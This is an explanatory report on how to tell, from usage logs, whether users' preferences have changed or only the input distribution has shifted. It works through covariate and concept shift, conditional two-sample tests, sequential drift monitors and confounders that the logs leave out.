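# Detecting when users' preferences have changed rather than the input distribution

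## What a deployed system records, and what a preference is

Detecting preference change means working out, from records of how people use a system, whether they now want different things. The problem arises wherever software chooses what people see and learns from their reactions, as on news sites, online shops, video platforms and AI assistants. Such a system usually relies on a statistical model, fitted to past behaviour, that predicts how a user will respond to a given option. Sooner or later the predictions become less accurate. This may be because users want different things, but they may also be arriving at different hours or in a worse mood, other people may have joined, or the system may have started showing a different selection. The right fix depends on the cause, and the same records are often consistent with several causes.

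Statisticians and machine-learning researchers treat the problem as distribution shift, in which the data a system encounters in use no longer resemble the data its model learned from. Economists and philosophers have a much older dispute about what a preference is and how far choices reveal it. Both literatures are relevant because statistics can describe a change in what people do, but that isn't enough to show a change in what they want.

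### One line of a log

Suppose a streaming service records one line per viewing session. A line might show that at 21:10 on a Tuesday, a subscriber of three years was shown ten titles on the home page on a television, with two documentaries in third and eighth place. The line also records the viewer's action, which was to start the documentary in third place and watch 41 minutes of it. Everything before the action is the input, written X. It covers the situation, what the service knows about the user, and the exposure, meaning which options the user saw and how prominently. The action is the response, written Y. A response can be a click, a purchase, a rating or, with an AI assistant, a wish the user states.

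Real logs follow this pattern, though each leaves out different information. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) released about 38 million records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, covering 1.1 million readers over six weeks. Each record gives the time, the device, the type of page, the articles in view and the articles the reader clicked. The researchers shuffled the articles in view to remove the effect of position, so the data show which headlines competed for a click but not which one was at the top. *TubiFM* (2026) describes the logs of the streaming service Tubi, which record the viewing time, the day and hour, the row of titles the viewer picked from, and whether the viewer arrived from the home page, by search or by autoplay. A new session starts after more than an hour of inactivity, a convention that counts a film interrupted by a long dinner as two sessions.

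Nobody can later use data that the designers leave out. *KuaiLive-M3* (2026), a live-streaming dataset, includes a table of live rooms that appeared on users' screens but that they did not enter. Without such a table, a fall in visits to cooking streams could mean either that users had lost interest or that the platform had shown fewer of them. *VK-LSVD* (2026), a dataset of more than 40 billion short-video exposures, has one row for each pair of user and video. Apart from a running total of watch time, the row keeps only the details of the first encounter. If a user liked a video one month and skipped it two months later, the dataset would have no separate record of the skip, which would have been among the clearest signs of a change in taste.

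### Preference, choice, belief, mood and habit

None of these logs records preferences directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person ranks one thing above another. Detecting change requires a slightly narrower definition, so in the rest of this report a preference is a person's lasting disposition to rank some options above others. Researchers can't observe this disposition, so they infer it from the person's responses.

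People use the word "preference" more loosely in ordinary speech. *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* (Hausman, 2012) distinguishes four meanings: enjoying one thing more than another, judging it better, favouring it (as a hiring policy favours a group), and choosing it. On the same evening, a viewer may enjoy thrillers more and judge documentaries a better use of her time, but put on a cartoon because the children are in the room, and the system would log only the cartoon.

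Guala, in *Preferences*, concludes that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that choices are evidence of them. The book gives the example of two diners who make the same choice with opposite preferences. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but goes to Bella Napoli because he believes Vesuvio is closed tonight. If Tony learns that Vesuvio is open, his choice changes but his preference doesn't. An observer can therefore infer preferences from choices only by already knowing the beliefs, and beliefs from choices only by already knowing the preferences. This is a problem for the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal to define preferences in terms of choices, without mental states. Under that definition, any changed choice would be a changed preference, so there would be nothing further to detect.

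Whether a change of belief counts as a change of preference depends on how the options are described. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities, and may drop it if she stops thinking so. Her ranking of toothpastes would then have changed, though she would still want sound teeth. By contrast, someone who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another need not have learned anything. The economists Stigler and Becker argued in 1977 that nearly everything people call preference change, including addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing, is consistent with stable preferences and new information about prices and income. According to the encyclopedia entry, their argument may not extend that far, because formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly tight constraints. The difference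 matters to a streaming service because one good film may well bring back a viewer who avoids documentaries because a friend called the new ones dull, but probably won't bring back one who has tired of the genre.

A choice also depends on the other options, even ones that nobody takes. Erna, a dinner guest in the same entry, declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness. She would have taken it if there had also been an orange, though she likes apples just as much in either case.

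Passing needs can also change what people choose. *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice* (March, Ting and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 people twice, five to ten days apart, once hungry after an overnight fast and once after a protein shake. Hungry participants more often chose the tasty food over the healthy one. Their choices between sooner and later rewards, and between money for themselves and money for a charity, showed no detectable change. The effect on food was small and only just significant (p = 0.049), though it was stronger when the analysis used each person's own change in reported hunger. The encyclopedia entry allows for calling these temporary effects of hunger "visceral preferences", but that usage would be awkward for a service, which would have to retrain its model whenever users got hungry or ate. Mood raises the same difficulty, because a viewer can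 want something light after a bad day without losing her interest in history.

People can keep choosing something out of habit after they stop liking it. Psychologists generally treat a habit as a learned link between a cue and an action, so that the cue alone prompts the action. In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 cinema-goers boxes of popcorn that was either an hour or a week old. People with a strong popcorn habit ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale, although they disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did. People with weak habits ate much less of the stale popcorn than the fresh. When another 60 participants watched music videos in a meeting room, even those with strong habits ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh.

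*On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests another explanation. A film may feel incomplete without popcorn to people who regularly eat it, in which case they were pursuing a goal and put up with the taste. The second experiment by Neal and colleagues makes this less likely. When habitual eaters in the same cinema had to use their non-dominant hand, which interrupts the automatic movement, the freshness of the popcorn mattered to them again. Still, *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* notes that a clean split between habits and goals is doubtful in humans. A steady response in a log can therefore hide a preference that has gone, and a new screen layout might change the response by breaking a routine that had little to do with preference.

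*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a related problem. It gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host assumes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest had been hoping someone would take it away. In the model, each item on a platform appeals with probability *p* to an impulsive part of the user, who then moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, a reflective part decides whether to stay, and after each item that part still wants more with probability *q*. If *p* is zero, longer sessions indicate a higher *q* and a happier user. If *p* is above zero, sessions can also lengthen because *p* has risen, and the user then stays after they have stopped benefiting. Session length alone does not distinguish a rise in *p* from a rise in *q*. The paper treats the reflective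 part's ranking as the user's actual preference, which is a value judgement but suits a definition based on lasting dispositions.

Some of the variation is plain chance. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, write a user's rating of an item as

r = ⟨π_t, v⟩ + ε_t

Here π_t is a list of numbers representing the user's tastes at time t, v is a list of the same length describing the item, the brackets measure how well the two match, and ε_t is random noise. A preference change is a change in π, but a single low rating may be due to noise alone.

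All of this assumes that there is a lasting π. Some psychologists hold that people construct their overall preferences when asked, under the influence of wording and setting. If that were the whole truth, a service looking for preference change would have no stable preference to track. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more mildly that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those. On that view, something durable does exist in the values, norms and reasons behind the preferences.

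### Covariate shift and concept shift

Over many sessions, a log approximates a joint distribution P(X,Y), which gives how often each input occurs together with each response. It splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how often each response follows a given input. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same recorded input now gets a different response. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption where inputs cause responses, which is roughly the case for a viewer responding to what is on a screen. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) uses a news reader to illustrate both shifts. Concept shift occurs when the reader's interests change while the supply of articles stays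 the same, and covariate shift occurs when the articles change but the interests don't.

The terms vary by author. The survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution and "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) alone. Others use "real concept drift" for what this report calls concept shift. Some definitions are also loose. Wong's lecture notes *Distribution shift* (2022) first describe covariate shift as leaving "the label distribution" unchanged, which a reader could take to mean the overall share of each response, but that share often changes under covariate shift too. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists separately the cases where P(X) and P(Y) both change while P(Y|X) stays the same.

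Whether a change counts as concept shift depends on which variables the designers include in X. In an example from *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), a user's mood determines which recommendations the user likes. If users' moods worsen in June and the log has no field for mood, the same recorded inputs get different responses, which is concept shift by definition. The same events would be covariate shift if the log included mood. Concept shift can therefore occur even when users' preferences have not changed.

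Detecting a change in preferences also requires inputs that occur both before and after the change. If the streaming service launches an app for car dashboards in June, there are no dashboard sessions from May to compare with. Chen and Xia (2026) show in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that where old and new inputs don't overlap, the usual measure of concept shift can take any value. They instead pair old inputs with nearby new ones and compare responses across the pairs, which gives a definite number that depends on what counts as nearby.

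### Documentaries in May and June

Viewers of the imaginary streaming service choose a documentary in 28% of sessions in May and 19% in June. At least four explanations fit these figures.

| Story | Sessions with the higher documentary rate | Their share of all sessions, May to June | Their documentary rate, May to June | Rate in other sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fewer weekday sessions | Weekday | 60% to 30% | 40%, unchanged | 10% |
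| (b) Weekday viewers choose differently | Weekday | 60%, unchanged | 40% to 25% | 10% |
| (c) Fewer enthusiasts | Documentary enthusiasts | 60% to 30% | 40%, unchanged | 10% |
| (d) Recommendations changed tastes | Weekday | 60%, unchanged | 40% to 25% | 10% |

The May figure is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28% under every explanation. If weekday sessions shrink to 30% of the total, June comes to 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19%, even though viewers on any given day choose as they did before. If the weekday share stays at 60% and the weekday rate drops to 25%, June comes to 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 10% = 19%. Changing both, to a weekday share of 50% and a weekday rate of 28%, also gives 19%. *Learning under Concept Drift* reports that the two kinds of change often occur together in practice.

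Story (c) works like (a), except that the mix of people changes rather than the mix of days. Perhaps documentary enthusiasts cancelled their subscriptions, or a football promotion brought in viewers with other interests. The average taste has changed even though no individual's has. This is covariate shift if the log identifies the enthusiasts. Otherwise, the same recorded inputs lead to fewer documentary choices, and the departure of some viewers looks like a change in the preferences of those who stayed.

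In story (d), the service had spent the spring promoting thrillers. After weeks of them, weekday viewers who see the same screen as in May pick the documentary less often because they have come to like thrillers more. The mere-exposure effect, a known psychological tendency to like things more after seeing them repeatedly, could cause this change. In one advertising experiment that Curmei and colleagues cite, each further showing of a product image raised its rated attractiveness by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The effect may be stronger or weaker on a real platform.

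The service has to respond differently in each case. When only the inputs have changed, the May data are still valid and only need new weights. The formula in Wong's notes weights each old record by the new frequency of its input divided by the old frequency. In story (a), weekday sessions get a weight of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 and weekend sessions 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The reweighted May data then predict a documentary share of 0.5 × 24% + 1.75 × 4% = 19%, which matches the share observed in June. The same weights work in (c) if the service can identify the enthusiasts. If the service instead retrained a model on June data alone and ignored the day, the model would predict documentaries in 19% of weekday sessions, although viewers still want them in 40%.

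Reweighting does not help in story (b). The calendar has not changed, so every weight equals 1 and the May data still predict 28%. The model has to learn the new weekday rate from new responses. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* calls concept shift the hardest kind of dataset shift because no method can be robust in advance to arbitrary changes in how responses depend on inputs, so more learning is unavoidable.

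Relearning would also make the predictions accurate in story (d), but it would do harm there. The retrained model ranks documentaries lower, viewers see fewer of them, and their tastes may drift further in the direction the service has already pushed them. The service would then treat the result of its own influence as what its users want. Whether that influence amounts to manipulation is a separate question. But stories (b) and (d) have the same shares and rates, and their logs of inputs and responses from May and June could be identical. This is a failure of identification, because the available data cannot single out one explanation, however much of it there is. Telling the two stories apart requires finding out what the same viewers would have chosen in June if the service had recommended something else in the spring.

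## Telling a change in inputs from a change in responses

The service can still use the May and June logs to tell story (a), in which people watched less on weekdays but chose as before, from stories (b) and (d), in which weekday viewers chose differently. It has to compare responses to the same input in May and in June. Many monitoring systems don't make this comparison, because they track only the inputs or only a model's errors.

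### Monitoring the inputs alone

Inputs are easy to monitor because they are fully available before the user responds. But in many applications, responses arrive very late, only in part, or never, according to *STUDD* (2021), a paper on detecting change without them. An input monitor compares this month's inputs with those of a reference month and raises an alarm when the two distributions differ.

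A test on the inputs can't detect the change in story (b), however many sessions it uses. Weekday sessions are 60% of the total in both months, so any statistic computed from the inputs has the same distribution in June as in May. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves a version of this for models that rank company shares, showing that no alarm built from scores of the inputs does better than guessing if only P(Y|X) has changed.

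Input monitors are still widely used to detect concept shift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that they rely on the assumption that P(X) and P(Y|X) often change together. That may be reasonable for a factory sensor, but it's a poor assumption for preferences, since a viewer can tire of documentaries without changing when or on what device they watch. In *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, Oda (2026) tested several measures of change on 202 pairs of datasets, some differing in their inputs and some in how responses depend on inputs. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, the measures that compared only inputs scored 0.0 at identifying the pairs with changed responses, because they rated every pair with changed inputs as more different than every pair with changed responses.

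Input monitoring does help with reweighting, the correction that works in story (a). *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) gives a way to check that the weights make the old inputs match the new ones. The check runs as new sessions arrive and needs no responses. But even if the inputs match, weekday viewers may no longer choose as they did. As *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes, tests for covariate shift assume that P(Y|X) is unchanged, which usually can't be verified without testing it explicitly.

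### Comparing responses to the same input

For the documentary example, the explicit test is short. Take 1,000 weekday sessions from each month, with documentary rates of 40% and 25%. If the true rate had not changed, the best estimate of it would be the pooled 32.5%, and the difference between the two months would have a standard error of

√(0.325 × 0.675 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.021

The observed difference of 0.15 is about 7.2 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a trillion trials.

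The fall in the overall documentary share is also far too large to be chance, but it doesn't distinguish story (a) from story (b). If 1,000 weekday sessions are 60% of May's total, the service had about 1,667 sessions that month. With the same total in June, a fall from 28% to 19% gives z ≈ 6.1 in both stories. The weekday comparison separates them because in story (a) the weekday rate is 40% in both months, so the expected z is zero.

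The calculation treats sessions as independent, but they often aren't, because one viewer may contribute many. Suppose each month's 1,000 sessions came from a different set of 100 viewers, with ten sessions each and a correlation of 0.3 between any two sessions by the same viewer. The variance would then be 3.7 times as large, and z would drop to about 3.7. That is still strong evidence, but a weaker result could easily lose significance once the analyst allowed for repeat viewers.

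If the service had no weekday sessions in June, perhaps because of a long outage, we couldn't test whether weekday responses had changed, even if weekend rates matched. The dashboard app with no May sessions had the same problem. Tests of this kind require overlap between the inputs of the two periods, and poorly chosen inputs can remove it entirely. For example, if X includes the calendar date, no May input recurs in June, so the two months will look too different to compare even if the service is stable.

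### Hu and Lei's test

With only two kinds of day, an analyst can make one comparison for each. Real inputs include the hour, the device, the viewer's history and the titles on the screen, so hardly any two sessions have the same input. The general null hypothesis is that P(Y|X = x) is the same in both periods for almost every input x that occurs. *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Lei, 2020) proposed a test of this hypothesis that works with many inputs at once. *De-biased Two-Sample U-Statistics With Application To Conditional Distribution Testing* (Chen and Lei, 2024) gives the compact form that the method later took. Applied to May and June, this form works as follows.

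1. Set aside part of the data from each month for fitting, and keep the rest for the test.
2. Give every session a score s(x, y), the estimated probability of response y to input x in May divided by its probability in June. A high score marks a response more typical of May. The analyst can estimate the score with two classifiers that guess which month a session came from, one using the input and the response, the other using the input alone. Dividing the first classifier's odds by the second's gives the score, up to a constant.
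3. Give every May session a weight w(x), the frequency of its input in June divided by its frequency in May. The classifier that uses the input alone provides this too.
4. Compare every May session i with every June session j, and add up the weights of the May sessions that have the lower score:

U = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ w(xᵢ) · 1[s(xᵢ, yᵢ) < s(xⱼ, yⱼ)]

Here m and n are the numbers of May and June sessions, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Ties count as half on average.

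If the null hypothesis is true, U has an expected value of 1/2. The weights make the May inputs match the June inputs, so if responses to each input are unchanged, a weighted May session and a June session are equally likely to score higher. If P(Y|X) has changed and the score is right, June sessions tend to score lower, and the expected value falls below 1/2.

The documentary example is small enough to compute exactly. In story (b), a weekday documentary scores 0.40/0.25 = 1.6, any other weekday choice scores 0.60/0.75 = 0.8, and every weekend choice scores 1. All weights are 1 because the mix of days is the same. The expected U is 0.437.

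In story (a), a crude score that ranks documentaries above everything else gives an expected U of 0.455 without weights. This looks like a changed response, but the only change is that weekday sessions became rarer. With weights of 0.5 for weekday sessions and 1.75 for weekend ones, documentaries make up 19% of the May sessions as well, and the expected U is exactly 1/2.

In their 2020 version, Hu and Lei compare each of K June sessions with its own separate batch of May sessions. That gives K independent numbers, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the null hypothesis. A uniform variable has a variance of 1/12, so the test statistic is T = √(12K) × (1/2 − the average of the K numbers). At the 5% level, the test rejects when T exceeds 1.64. With the exact score and large batches, about 57 June sessions would raise the expected T in story (b) to that threshold. The service would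 need many more sessions to fit the classifiers.

A poor score makes the test miss real changes but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate, whereas poor weights do raise it. Hu and Lei simulated four kinds of data with five inputs and between 200 and 5,000 sessions in the second sample. The false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended 5% with true weights or weights from a well-fitting classifier, but the test failed to control false alarms in all four cases when the weights came from random forests, a popular general-purpose classifier. An analyst can't detect this problem from the p-value alone, so Hu and Lei suggest checking how well the classifier does on data it wasn't fitted to. Chen and Lei add a correction that removes the largest part of the error from estimating the weights, though the weights still have to be reasonably accurate.

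In *A Nonparametric Two-sample Conditional Distribution Test*, Yan and Zhang (2022) object that the right classifier is rarely obvious and that splitting the data wastes much of it. Their test needs no density ratios. It compares sessions with similar inputs across the two months and measures how far apart their responses are. It works with small samples, but the number of operations grows with the fourth power of the sample size. For the 2,000 weekday sessions above, that is on the order of 16 trillion operations, so I expect the test to suit surveys better than platform logs.

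### Conditional independence and DetectShift

We can also state this question in terms of conditional independence. Let M be the month in which a session took place. P(Y|X) is the same in both months exactly when Y is independent of M given X, meaning that once we know the input, knowing the month does not help predict the response. Statisticians have many tests of conditional independence, and it would be convenient to use them here.

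Yan and Zhang warn that tests of conditional independence don't automatically apply here, because they assume that all three variables are random, whereas an analyst who takes 1,000 sessions from each month has fixed the months in advance. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026) give a simple fix in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*. The analyst draws the number of May sessions at random from a binomial distribution, discards a few sessions to match, and shuffles the rest. The result behaves like a random sample of all three variables, so any conditional independence test keeps its large-sample guarantees. They also show that Hu and Lei's statistic is a special case of a second approach, which reweights one sample and then applies an ordinary two-sample test.

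A p-value gives no idea of how much of a change comes from inputs and how much from responses. DetectShift, a software package that Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) present in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, measures both on one scale. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence of the joint distribution splits exactly:

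KL(X,Y) = KL(X) + KL(Y|X)

The package estimates the total and the input part using classifiers that predict which dataset a record came from. It then subtracts the input part from the total to get the response part. The true values are easy to work out for the documentary example.

| What happened between May and June | Input part | Response part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday share falls from 60% to 30% | 0.184 | 0 | 0.184 |
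| Weekday documentary rate falls from 40% to 25% | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Share falls to 50% and rate to 28% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.036 |

The documentary share falls from 28% to 19% in every row, but the totals differ by a factor of six. The size of the total is a poor guide to urgency, because the change that matters most to the service, in the middle row, has the smallest total.

Maia Polo and colleagues simulated data in which they could change the inputs and the responses separately. Each test detected its own kind of change and was unaffected by the other. DetectShift did about as well as specialised tests on inputs and much better on responses. An older method that sorts the data into bins had the same power with 4 inputs as DetectShift had with 400. They also mixed images of handwritten digits from two collections. DetectShift detected a difference in the images but no clear change in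 how digits depend on images. Reweighting the old images then improved predictions on the mixture, as it should when only the inputs have changed.

The package tests for changed inputs by shuffling the labels that mark which dataset each example came from, which controls the false-alarm rate exactly. The test for changed responses has a weaker guarantee because it relies on a fitted model of how the responses (Y) depend on the inputs (X). Its false-alarm rate can exceed the intended level by up to the error in that model.

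### Why the test needs assumptions

Such caveats are unavoidable. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that when X is continuous, no test can be both valid and useful without further assumptions. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every continuous distribution in which the null hypothesis holds, its chance of detecting any real change is also at most 5%, however large the sample. Tests of ordinary independence, with no X to hold fixed, don't have this problem, since shuffling the data always gives a valid test.

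The reason is roughly that no two sessions start at exactly the same instant. If documentary rates could change sharply from one millisecond to the next, in the same pattern every month, the May sessions might have started at moments when the rate was high and the June sessions at moments when it was low. Nobody believes this, but the data can't rule it out. Lee and colleagues proved the corresponding result for two samples of fixed size.

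The theorem doesn't apply if X takes only a few values, so it doesn't affect the weekday test. For continuous inputs, an analyst has to assume something, usually that responses vary smoothly enough with the input or that the weights are accurate. These assumptions are often reasonable, but a finding that P(Y|X) changed then depends on the chosen assumption being true.

Using many inputs also causes practical problems. The more the service records about each session, the more easily a classifier can tell the months apart, and the more extreme the weights become. With AI assistants, the input is a whole conversation, which software typically represents as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that density ratios collapse with such representations. Oda's experiments, which compared two ways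 of measuring the change in responses, are more encouraging. With 256 variables, a method based on nearest neighbours did no better than guessing, even with more data, but a method based on classifiers still worked after a switch to a stronger classifier. However, only two of the 256 variables mattered, and a real conversation is unlikely to be so simple.

### Monitoring over time

A deployed service doesn't compare two finished months. Sessions keep arriving, and it wants to know soon after something has changed.

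A monitor can't detect a change in responses until those responses arrive. A click arrives within seconds, but a cancelled subscription may take a month to show up. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) measured the effect of this delay on a monitor that tracks inputs and responses separately. The monitor detected a change in responses after 1,300 records when responses were immediate, after 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 records late, and after 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late. The delay didn't affect how quickly it detected changes in inputs. If a service's responses are slow, its operators will therefore have a period when they can tell that inputs have changed but not whether responses have.

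Frequent checking also makes false alarms more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every night for 30 nights on independent data, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. When Oda repeatedly tested changes that were right at the borderline, the tests gave a confident answer in 63% of runs, split almost evenly between the two possible answers.

Test martingales solve this by treating the test as a series of bets. *Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) describes a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis on each new observation, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, by Ville's inequality. The service can therefore check after every session and raise an alarm when the wealth reaches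 20, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

For weekday sessions, the null hypothesis might be that the documentary rate is still 40%, and the gambler might bet that it has dropped to 25%. Each documentary multiplies the wealth by 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, and each other choice multiplies it by 0.75/0.60 = 1.25. If the rate is still 40%, the average factor is 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is 25%, the wealth grows by about 5% per session and reaches 20 after roughly 60 weekday sessions. This calculation assumes the old rate is known exactly, but a real service would have to estimate it.

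Zheng and Zhang's test handles general inputs by pairing two responses to the same input. A service can create these pairs by having its May model simulate a response to each June session and matching it with the viewer's actual response. The test avoids density ratios because both responses share an input. But any input the model had learned badly will also look like a change.

### Error-rate detectors and conformal martingales

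The most common monitors don't distinguish a change in inputs from a change in responses. According to the survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), the most widely studied and applied detectors track a model's performance. DDM raises an alarm when the error rate climbs well above its previous low, and ADWIN does so when the average error in recent data differs from the earlier average.

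The documentary example shows how errors can mislead. Suppose a model predicts whichever response is more likely. Documentaries never pass 50%, so it always predicts "something else" and is wrong in 28% of sessions in May. In June it is wrong in 19% of sessions in both story (a) and story (b). A detector that flags only rising errors would flag neither story, and one that flags any difference would flag both. Predicting probabilities doesn't solve the problem. In story (b), the model's average squared error improves from 0.180 to 0.162 because viewers have become more predictable, even though its weekday predictions are now 15 points too high.

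The problem extends beyond this example. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the connection between a model's loss and real changes in P(Y|X) "rather vague" and concludes that loss-based detectors are generally unsuitable for monitoring. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) notes that DDM and ADWIN can raise an alarm just because one response has become more common overall.

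Conformal martingales track how unusual each new record is instead of the error rate. For each new record, the monitor computes how badly it fits the model and finds the share of earlier records that fit worse. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a gambler who bets that they aren't makes no money on average. A change in inputs can also make the shares uneven, so a standard conformal martingale may raise an alarm in story (a) too. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed that these martingales do not in general distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In one of their simulations, only a small fraction of the martingales detected a shift that lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points.

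Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, splits the evidence from a conformal martingale into two parts, one for "concept shift" and one for "label shift". Vovk defines concept shift as a change in P(X|Y), the inputs that go with a given response, whereas a service needs to detect a change in P(Y|X). In story (a), the share of documentary viewing that happens on weekdays drops from 86% to 63%. Vovk's method would count that as concept shift, although P(Y|X) hasn't changed.

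### Monitors that separate the two shifts

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) monitors P(Y|X) directly, using two conformal martingales. One tracks only the inputs. The other, the main martingale, tracks how well the model fits each record. Once the input martingale detects a change, the main one begins reweighting earlier records to match the new inputs, much as Hu and Lei do. If the reweighting works, a harmless change in inputs causes no alarm. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, WATCH classifies the change as a concept shift. If both do, it classifies the change as a shift in inputs too extreme to correct.

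The researchers changed the responses in three datasets, on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors, and compared WATCH with direct tracking of the model's failures, controlling false alarms in the same way for both. On the medical data, WATCH detected the change after 116 records on average, and direct tracking after 537. WATCH was also more than three times as fast on the other two datasets. A mild change of inputs in the medical data triggered an alarm from the standard martingale but not from the weighted one.

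As Prinster and colleagues state, an alarm from WATCH can still mean either a concept shift or bad weights, because the null hypothesis is that P(Y|X) is unchanged and the weights are right. The diagnostic rule can also go wrong when inputs and responses change at once. If the weekday share falls to 50% and the weekday rate to 28%, both martingales may react, and WATCH would then attribute the change to the inputs.

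Oda's monitor in *What Changed?* handles the same case the opposite way. It trains two classifiers to tell recent records from older ones, one using only the input and one using both the input and the response, and measures how much adding the response improves classification. If P(Y|X) hasn't changed, the true improvement is exactly zero, however far the inputs have moved. When the improvement is clearly above zero, the monitor reports a change in responses, even if the inputs have changed too. This seems the better rule for detecting preference change, since it doesn't dismiss a change in responses just because the inputs also changed.

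It also has a third verdict, "incomparable", for periods whose inputs barely overlap. Oda's companion paper proves that the more easily the inputs alone distinguish the two periods, the less the data can reveal of any change in responses. If June had no weekday sessions, the measured change in weekday responses would be zero, and a monitor without this verdict would report that responses were stable.

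Oda compared the monitor with several others on simulated streams of 20,000 records, with ten runs of each of four types. The monitor raised no false alarms, missed no changes and always identified the type of change correctly, but it needed 500 to 1,650 records to do so. A detector that used only inputs missed every change in responses. DDM raised an alarm in 80% of the runs in which nothing had changed. WATCH, in Oda's reimplementation, detected abrupt changes much faster, in 34 to 51 records, but missed three of five subtler ones when Oda set it to avoid false alarms. Oda invented the monitor and ran these tests, and 40 runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%.

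In the same simulations, retraining after every alarm used 2,000 labelled records per change in inputs and raised accuracy by 0.002. Retraining only when the monitor detected a change in responses saved those records and worked just as well when the responses had actually changed.

### When the deciding variable is missing from the log

Weekday viewers may still want what they wanted before, even if the periods overlap, the weights are accurate, and the test shows conclusively that these viewers respond differently to the same recorded input.

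The difficulty, as with the unlogged moods earlier, is the word "recorded". Let Z be something that affects what viewers choose but that the log leaves out. The response rate the service can see is an average over Z:

P(Y|X) = Σ_z P(Y|X, Z = z) P(Z = z|X)

P(Y|X) depends on how viewers respond given both X and Z, and on how often each value of Z occurs with the recorded input X. It changes if either of these does, and the log shows only the combined result.

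Suppose viewers choose a documentary 50% of the time when they are alone on a weekday evening and 10% of the time when children are in the room. In May, viewers are alone in 75% of weekday sessions, so the overall documentary rate is 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 10% = 40%. When the school holidays begin, they are alone in only 37.5% of sessions, and the rate falls to 0.375 × 50% + 0.625 × 10% = 25%. These are the same rates as in story (b), with the same z of 7.2, but nobody's taste has changed. A hundred times as many sessions would raise z to about 72 without revealing any more about the cause. If the log had recorded who was in the room, the test would have found no change within either group.

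Real data have the same problem. Maia Polo and colleagues applied DetectShift to monthly samples of a million Brazilians' credit records from August 2019 to May 2020. The inputs were five facts about each person's borrowing, and the response was whether the person later paid a debt late. When the pandemic arrived, the shift in responses grew relative to the shift in inputs. The researchers suspect that banks had helped borrowers with longer payment terms and lower interest rates, which were not among the five inputs. People with the same recorded history were paying differently, quite possibly because their circumstances had changed rather than their willingness to pay. Prinster and colleagues give a medical example in which a new microbe makes children more likely to develop sepsis. This is a concept shift for a model whose only input is the patient's age.

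Z could equally be a rival service's new series or an unrecorded type of user. A shift in Z can also hide a real change in preferences. If solitary viewers' taste for documentaries fell from 50% to 42% while the solitary share rose from 75% to about 94%, the weekday rate would stay at 40% and the test would detect no change.

An analyst can at least estimate how large a hidden change would have to be to explain the fall. If sessions come from two hidden groups, the share that must shift from one group to the other to lower the weekday rate by 15 points is 15 divided by the gap between the groups' documentary rates. With a gap of 40 points, that is 37.5% of sessions, a shift that school holidays might cause. With a gap of 20 points, it is 75%, which would be hard to miss. If the gap is under 15 points, that variable can't account for the fall by itself. The analyst has to estimate the gap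 from data outside the log, such as a survey.

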